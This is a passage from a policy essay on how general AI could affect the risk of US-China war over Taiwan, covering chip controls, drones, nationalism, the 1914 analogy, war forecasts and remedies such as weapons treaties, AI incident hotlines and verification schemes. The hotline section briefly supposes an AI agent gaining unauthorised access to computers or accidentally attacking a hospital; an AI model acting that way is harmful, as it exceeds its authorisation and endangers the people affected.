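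Pham and Scholten argue that controls on chips also give China the strongest possible reason to build an industry that needs no foreign parts. American subsidies for factories at home reduce what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell, and perhaps its willingness to fight. As each side becomes less vulnerable to losing its supply of chips, it also has less to lose from a war. But Pham and Scholten admit that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer the controls, since the chips also run autonomous weapons and military command systems.

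US controls on chip technology exports to China have been inconsistent. The United States lifted its limits on chip design software in July 2025, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case in January 2026, and later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. This unpredictability may itself be harmful because it gives Chinese leaders little reason to expect trade to continue, and the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to last.

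Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the protection Taiwan gains from American dependence on its chips could become a trap for the United States. If that dependence deters China by making American intervention more likely, then a war that breaks out anyway is also more likely to become a war between two nuclear powers.

### Drones and identity across the strait

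China and Taiwan both plan to use drones in large numbers. Campbell (2026) writes in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* that Taiwan hopes advanced chips and drone swarms together can deter Beijing, though it faces political and commercial obstacles. In 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones over two years, about as many as Ukraine made every nine days in 2024. China has a huge civilian drone industry and has turned retired J-6 fighters into uncrewed aircraft that could use up Taiwan's air-defence missiles before crewed aircraft arrive.

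National identity makes a settlement harder. In surveys by National Chengchi University in Taipei, the share of people who call themselves only Taiwanese rose from about 18 per cent in 1992 to more than 60 per cent by the mid-2020s, while the share who call themselves only Chinese fell from about a quarter to less than 3 per cent. Most people in Taiwan still prefer the present arrangement to a declaration of independence any time soon. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that the growing rejection of unification makes a conciliatory government in Taipei less likely, so Beijing may lose hope of getting the island peacefully, which would be a second closing window, unrelated to AI.

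Opinion in mainland China is harder to gauge. Pham and Scholten describe unification by force as popular there. In a survey that Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li published in 2023, 55 per cent of respondents supported a full-scale war to take Taiwan, but only about 1 per cent rejected every option except war. In a 2024 survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, 55 per cent agreed that China should not use force over Taiwan under any circumstances. Answers clearly depend on the wording, but the surveys suggest that people are more likely to accept a war than to demand one.

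Economic problems at home may restrain Xi. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list youth unemployment and the property slump among his reasons to avoid risking a war, along with doubts about an army that has little combat experience and has had corruption scandals. But under diversionary war theory, in which leaders fight abroad to distract the public from domestic problems, the same unemployment would be a reason to fight.

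The dispute over Taiwan involves chips, drones, nationalism and export controls. But Beijing does not seem to hold the belief that had the largest effect in the worked example, that American AI is about to become decisive.

### The comparison with 1914

People who fear that several dangers could combine often cite the start of the First World War. Europe's great powers were in an arms race, nationalism was widespread, Germany feared a rising Russia, and military plans depended on railway timetables.

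These factors strengthened one another before the First World War. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its army forward. Russia was expanding that army and building railways toward the German border, work due to finish around 1917, so the German plan would soon stop working. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win one. The German timetable made Russia's build-up more frightening. It also meant that when Russia mobilised over a quarrel in the Balkans, Germany attacked Belgium and France.

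Historians dispute nearly every part of this story. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders deliberately risked war to make their country dominant. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility among leaders in several capitals who failed to see what they were doing. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the mobilisation timetables. Marc Trachtenberg answered that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant and had not lost control of events. If he is right, the timetables limited their options but did not force them into war.

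Nationalism's role is also less clear than it once seemed. Jeffrey Verhey found that the cheering crowds of August 1914 in Germany were largely urban and middle class, and that many other people were afraid. Some historians have argued that Germany's elite wanted a war to contain the socialists, who had become the largest party in parliament in 1912. If so, inequality was also a factor. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a war to strengthen the socialists.

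Most of the conditions present in 1914 also existed during the Moroccan crisis of 1911 and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, when the great powers did not fight each other. The combination was therefore not enough by itself to cause war, and we can't tell from a single war which parts of it were necessary. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's most important trading partners, which gives reason to doubt that a "silicon shield" of dependence on Taiwan's chips would prevent a war.

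Nuclear weapons are the largest difference between 1914 and today. Leaders in 1914 could hope to win, and many expected a short war, whereas no American or Chinese leader can expect to come out ahead from a nuclear exchange. Second-strike capability also reduces the pressure to act quickly. German leaders believed they would lose by waiting, but a state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and find out what has happened. If AI appeared to put those submarines at risk, leaders would again feel some of the pressure to rush that they felt in 1914, even if Fearon is right that the submarines would be safe.

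Rendall and colleagues think a state might still risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and point out that the United States was prepared to risk it in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A war over Taiwan could also begin with a blockade or a clash at sea that neither side expected to become nuclear, and the lessons of 1914 still apply to that kind of conflict.

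The historian Niall Ferguson, who has written a book about the First World War, instead compares the contest between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race. His *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) says that this contest lacks the strategic doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War. The Cold War combined an arms race, deep hostility and fear of a rival's breakthrough without ending in a war between the superpowers, but it is a single case and included some very close calls.

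### When one factor weakens another

Drones can also reduce the danger from belief and nationalism, because in Ukraine they have mostly helped the side holding ground. Suppose that an attacker's drones cut its expected loss from 40 to 25, as before, but the defender's drones add 30. The loss is then 55, which is more than the gain of 48 from belief and nationalism together, so an attack that was worthwhile when only the attacker had drones no longer is. Which effect is larger around Taiwan depends partly on whether the island can build enough drones, and on whether China invades or blockades it.

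Drones may also give nationalists less to be angry about. If the American and Chinese aircraft that collided in April 2001 had been uncrewed, no Chinese pilot would have died.

Economic growth from AI could make war less attractive. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might ease tensions between states and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. The bargaining model shows one way growth could discourage war. If two countries become twice as rich, a war may destroy twice as much, while the island or border they dispute is worth the same as before. If each country's cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the range of deals both would accept doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

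But this works only if both countries grow. When just one does, its rival has a motive for preventive war. Growth that leaves many citizens without work may also do little to calm domestic politics. Abundance helps most with disputes over things that more wealth can buy, such as oil and farmland, and less with a dispute over sovereignty, such as the one over Taiwan. AI has also created new scarcities, in advanced chips and in the rare earth metals whose export China has restricted.

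Fear of AI can push rivals to talk. Katzke and Futerman conclude that because an AI race risks conflict, mutual restraint is the best course for every state involved. The Cuban missile crisis offers a precedent. Within a year of it, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

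Whether general AI makes war between two states more or less likely depends on what their leaders fear. If both fear losing control of AI, each benefits when the other is careful, and they have something to negotiate. If each fears that the other will control AI successfully, each has a reason to race or attack. Nationalism strengthens the second fear and makes negotiating look like surrender, so it can lead AI to raise the risk of war where it would otherwise have lowered it.

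General AI might eventually help with negotiations between states. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could monitor arms control agreements and might enable states to make binding commitments. Such commitments could matter more than any of the other benefits, because the lack of them drives preventive war in Fearon's model. But this help would come only once general AI exists, after the period when fear of falling behind is likely to be greatest.

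### Forecasts of great-power war

Few published forecasts of great-power war take AI into account, and none isolates its effect. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that rapid progress in AI could increase the risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts see a double-digit probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years. Such an invasion would become a war between great powers only if the United States fought.

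Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the last few hundred years. If that rate still held, the chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100 would be nearly 80 per cent. A 2022 forecast put the chance of a direct great-power war this century at about 45 per cent, after giving some weight to the possibility that the world has become safer since 1945. Five other forecasters reviewed it, and their combined estimate was 23.5 per cent. They discussed possible causes, including AI, climate change and a war over Taiwan, and how nuclear weapons have changed incentives.

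Spread evenly to 2100, those two forecasts come to about 0.8 and 0.3 per cent a year, but they are rough. The five forecasters also gave a 25 per cent chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, which is higher than the chance they gave of any great-power war. These two figures are consistent only if a war that large could happen without great powers fighting each other, and the forecasters were unsure whether the question allowed for that.

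In a survey published in 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, about 40 per cent of more than 350 experts expected another world war within ten years. This figure is the share of experts who expected a war, not the probability of one. If every expert had put the probability at 30 per cent, none would have said that they expected a war.

If the figure of 23.5 per cent were right and an AI race doubled the risk in every year, the chance of a great-power war by 2100 would rise to about 41 per cent, still below the original forecast of 45 per cent. Forecasters who looked at the same history therefore differ by more than the effect of doubling the yearly risk, so there is little hope of estimating the effect of AI from their forecasts.

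## What could weaken the links to war

Governments can try to reduce the risk of war before they know precisely how much AI adds to it. They could limit autonomous weapons, set up ways to talk in a crisis, make a rival's lead in AI less frightening, or compensate people whose work AI takes over. Because of the commitment problem, a promise between rivals is useful only if each can check that the other is keeping it, or if neither would gain much by cheating. Steps a government can take alone avoid this problem.

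### A treaty on autonomous weapons

A treaty requiring a human decision for every attack could make autonomous weapons less dangerous. Armed forces would need more people to use drones on a large scale, so using force would not become as easy. People would also have a chance to stop a clash between machines before it grew. Governments recognise both dangers. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a 2025 resolution expressed concern about "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts".

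The main talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

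The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

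Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. A resolution on autonomous weapons won 152 votes in 2023 (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (United Nations, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*). The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations.

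The states that matter most in a great-power war are less supportive. Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution in committee, while China and Israel abstained. Russia complained that the text undermined the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. At the November conference, Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding agreement, even though it is testing autonomous weapons.

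China says it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. To be banned, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once launched and able to learn to do things its designers did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would prohibit almost nothing.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva process and write one among themselves, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. States can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did with the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine. An autonomous weapons treaty without the great powers might discourage exports and make the weapons less acceptable,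 but it would do little to limit a war over Taiwan.

Compliance would be hard to check, because new software can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without changing how it looks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The state would give an outside body only a short code computed from the record. Inspectors investigating a suspicious attack could then ask for the record and check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the record. This might establish whether a person had ordered that attack, but a state could still keep autonomous software ready to install when war began.

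How much a treaty would help also depends on which weapons it bans. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would directly reduce the danger of machines reacting to each other in ways nobody intended. But drones that attack ships, aircraft and radars, which the United States and China would probably use most against each other, could remain legal.

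### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also limit autonomous weapons by refusing to let armed forces use their AI for such weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of rights, or for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that private companies should not constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

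On 27 February 2026, after negotiations broke down, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked these measures in March, and in August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). Her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

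On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, under a different and broader law. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the majority accepted that commanders could reasonably worry about software that might refuse a lawful task. The California ruling appeared to remain in force. Together, the two rulings suggest that an American company is allowed to refuse to supply AI for autonomous weapons, but can lose the government's business for doing so.

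A refusal has the most effect when the armed forces depend on the company. In March, Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. But a government with several suppliers needs only one to agree. If five companies each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all five would refuse about 3 per cent of the time. The software in small attack drones also doesn't require the most advanced models.

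Supplier limits are hard to verify from outside. A company may see how customers use a model on its own servers, but it knows much less about what happens on a closed military network. A rival government would know even less. It would also have little reason to restrain itself in return, because the limit binds only the country whose companies can refuse.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement was narrower. It addresses the danger of a machine launching the weapons, but a state could honour it and still let AI interpret radar signals or advise a president on whether to retaliate.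 A leader could therefore still wrongly conclude from an AI's output that an attack is under way.

The statement does not provide for inspections, and neither government is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command software. It may still be fairly stable, because leaders have their own reasons to keep such a decision for themselves.

In 2025 the General Assembly called for human control over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The three Western powers had already promised in 2022 to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, so their votes don't mean that they want to automate those decisions.

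### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

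On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to machines far more capable than people. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not define an incident or specify what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

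Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. That month the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the incident channel was still under development on 12 November.

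A working communication channel between governments could help them distinguish an accident from an attack. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American AI agent and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the United States would promptly report 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, a report should lower China's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 per cent. If the United States would send the same message in both cases, China learns nothing from it. The United States would therefore need to send evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed records of what the agent did.

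In the same example, silence raises the chance of an attack to 90 per cent. That could be dangerous if the American government has not heard about the accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He expects that they would do so if, for example, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

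A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the case of the misidentified Chinese ship, a hotline would have helped little until an American official doubted the report enough to use it. A hotline is cheap and could prevent some mistakes, but it depends on governments wanting to calm a crisis.

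### Why a treaty on general AI would be hard to enforce

Hotlines don't address the fear that a rival's lead in AI will become permanent. A treaty limiting military AI might, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military forms look alike and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. To detect cheating, inspectors might need to see a country's algorithms, training data and plans for using them. A state that allowed this would risk exposing its commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

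Nuclear inspections are easier than AI inspections because nuclear technology is confined to fairly few specialised sites. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections, would not work for the most general AI models.

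Governments may be able to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, but kept the space rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. These decisions about how to use the two technologies made them easy to tell apart.

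Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies do something similar for AI. Its members could put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on special hardware or separate networks, and require that their decisions come with explanations people can check. Audits would test whether members complied. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

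Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from firms that follow the rules. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also help with enforcement, as customs agencies do under the Kimberley Process, which regulates the diamond trade to keep out stones that finance rebel groups.

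States would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to a state, and secretly breaking it brings 4 for each month that nobody notices. Cheating brings only 12 if other members discover it after three months, but 24 if they take six. If cheating brought a decisive advantage worth 100 at once, even very fast detection would not deter it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this problem. Their cartel requires that secret advantages be small and short-lived, and that the first state with general AI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore reduce suspicion in ordinary military competition, but it would probably fail if leaders believed that the winner would take everything.

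A digital mark also identifies only systems whose owners chose to mark them. A state could leave its most dangerous system unmarked. A civilian model that is about to become general AI might also frighten a rival, even if the army is not using it.

Computing power may be easier to monitor than software, because training the largest models requires big data centres. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a rival country's AI computing power without its cooperation. This could reveal roughly how large the rival's AI programme is, but not what it is for. A treaty that capped total computing power would not have to separate civilian from military AI, but each country would have to give up some civilian uses too.

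### Making attacks pointless

The "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States doesn't require an agreement with China. They want the country to be able to survive the transition to general AI whichever state leads, an idea inspired by changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A resilient AI industry and better defences would make a preventive attack less rewarding. They would also make a rival's lead less likely to be fatal, which would reduce a state's fear of falling behind.

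Mueller describes the problems with such defences in his chapter of the Perry World House collection. A country pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Private companies may not want to pay for spare data centres or accept the delays that tighter security causes. Hardening data centres could also make China trust the United States less, if that trust rests partly on China's ability to damage American AI in an emergency. But protecting a data centre is still less threatening than building more missiles, and Mueller thinks better ways to identify a secret attacker would be useful under almost any strategy.

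Mazarr would combine resilience with diplomacy. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He mostly wants the two countries to refrain from attacking AI development rather than from developing AI. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and would learn as much as it could about Chinese progress.

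Mazarr concedes that states trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Promises are more useful alongside hardened facilities, because a state then loses less if the other side breaks its word. But his call for better intelligence could undermine the reassurance that promises offer. If American spies broke into a Chinese AI company's network to measure its progress, the company might reasonably suspect that they were there to sabotage it.

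India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite several rounds of fighting. The agreement suggests that hostile states can protect one class of targets, but both countries have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to avoid such attacks even without the agreement. AI facilities would also be harder to list, since many serve ordinary businesses.

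As of December 2026, the rideout strategy and Resilient Equilibrium remain proposals. The September summit created a place to discuss Mazarr's promises, but the announced terms don't include a commitment not to attack AI facilities.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

Slower development could make shifts in power more gradual, which in Fearon's model makes war less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

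Outside evaluators could help check whether companies keep their promises, but China would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, and vice versa. Coordinating the pace of AI development would therefore require some international verification, which does not yet exist. Trump has also rejected slowing down.

The main objection to restraint is that it lets a rival take the lead. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in the VOA report that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, an American pause might just give China time to catch up. The world would then have the same dangerous technology, perhaps controlled by a government that Americans trust less.

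Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that a lead in general AI may not be worth winning. He says researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it, so both countries would lose if either built it first. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race. If he is right, each country has a reason to hold back even without trusting the other. But a government that thinks it can control its own AI will not be convinced, and one that expects its rival to continue regardless may still prefer to go first.

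IFP instead wants to lengthen the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures to stop rivals from copying American models. The lead would give the United States time to manage the risks. With a 12-month lead, for example, it could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. This answers the objection from an American point of view, but it makes the problem worse for China, which would see the controls and the growing gap and might not believe that the United States intended to use the extra time for caution.

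In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) questions whether a country loses its advantage by being cautious. He describes competition in AI as partly a marathon, where success depends on the gains from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose a fast country gains 100 from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful one gains 80 and loses 10. The careful country is then ahead, 70 to 60. This is a good reason to invest in safety if the competition lasts for decades, but not if the first country to reach general AI can end it.

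The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause by one country, when the lead is small and being first matters enormously. It is much weaker against measures that take little time, such as outside testing, or against a pause that both sides can verify. Abraham and colleagues found that the threat to resume racing works least well when general AI seems close, so a mutual pause could still fail at that point.

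### Compensating people who lose work

Compensating people who lose work to AI could weaken the link between inequality and nationalism, and a government can do this without a rival's agreement. No study has tested whether such compensation changes how people vote. The nearest evidence comes from research on trade, factory automation and cuts to public spending.

In a 2011 article, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that George W. Bush lost more support in the 2004 presidential election where more Americans had lost jobs to foreign competition. Bush's loss of support was smaller where more of those workers had received government help. This is evidence that compensation reduces anger at the government in office, but not that it reduces nationalism.

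Research on Europe is more directly relevant. Tim Vlandas and Daphne Halikiopoulou found that economically insecure people were less likely to support far-right parties where welfare policies were more generous. Thiemo Fetzer (2019) found that British welfare cuts after 2010 increased support for the UK Independence Party, and estimated that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to remain in the European Union. But cutting a benefit people rely on may anger them more than a new benefit would please them. In a 2019 study of automation, Jane Gingrich found little sign that compensation kept vulnerable workers from turning to right-wing populists.

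Retraining might do more for people's standing than cash does, because it can lead to another job. Benjamin Hyman studied American workers who had applied for help after losing jobs to trade, comparing those whose applications went to more lenient officials with those whose applications went to stricter ones. He found that retraining and other help raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. He did not measure whether the help changed how they voted. The programme was for people harmed by trade rather than by machines, and it stopped accepting new applications in July 2022.

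Programmes like this would miss many of the people AI seems to affect most. A graduate who never gets a first job has no lost wage to replace. Governments could instead subsidise firms that hire beginners, but it is unknown whether this would affect support for nationalist parties. Payments also may not replace the sense of purpose that many of the workers Jacobs surveyed want from a job. Compensation may be worth paying for other reasons, but the evidence on whether it reduces nationalist voting is mixed, and nobody has shown that it makes a government less likely to go to war.
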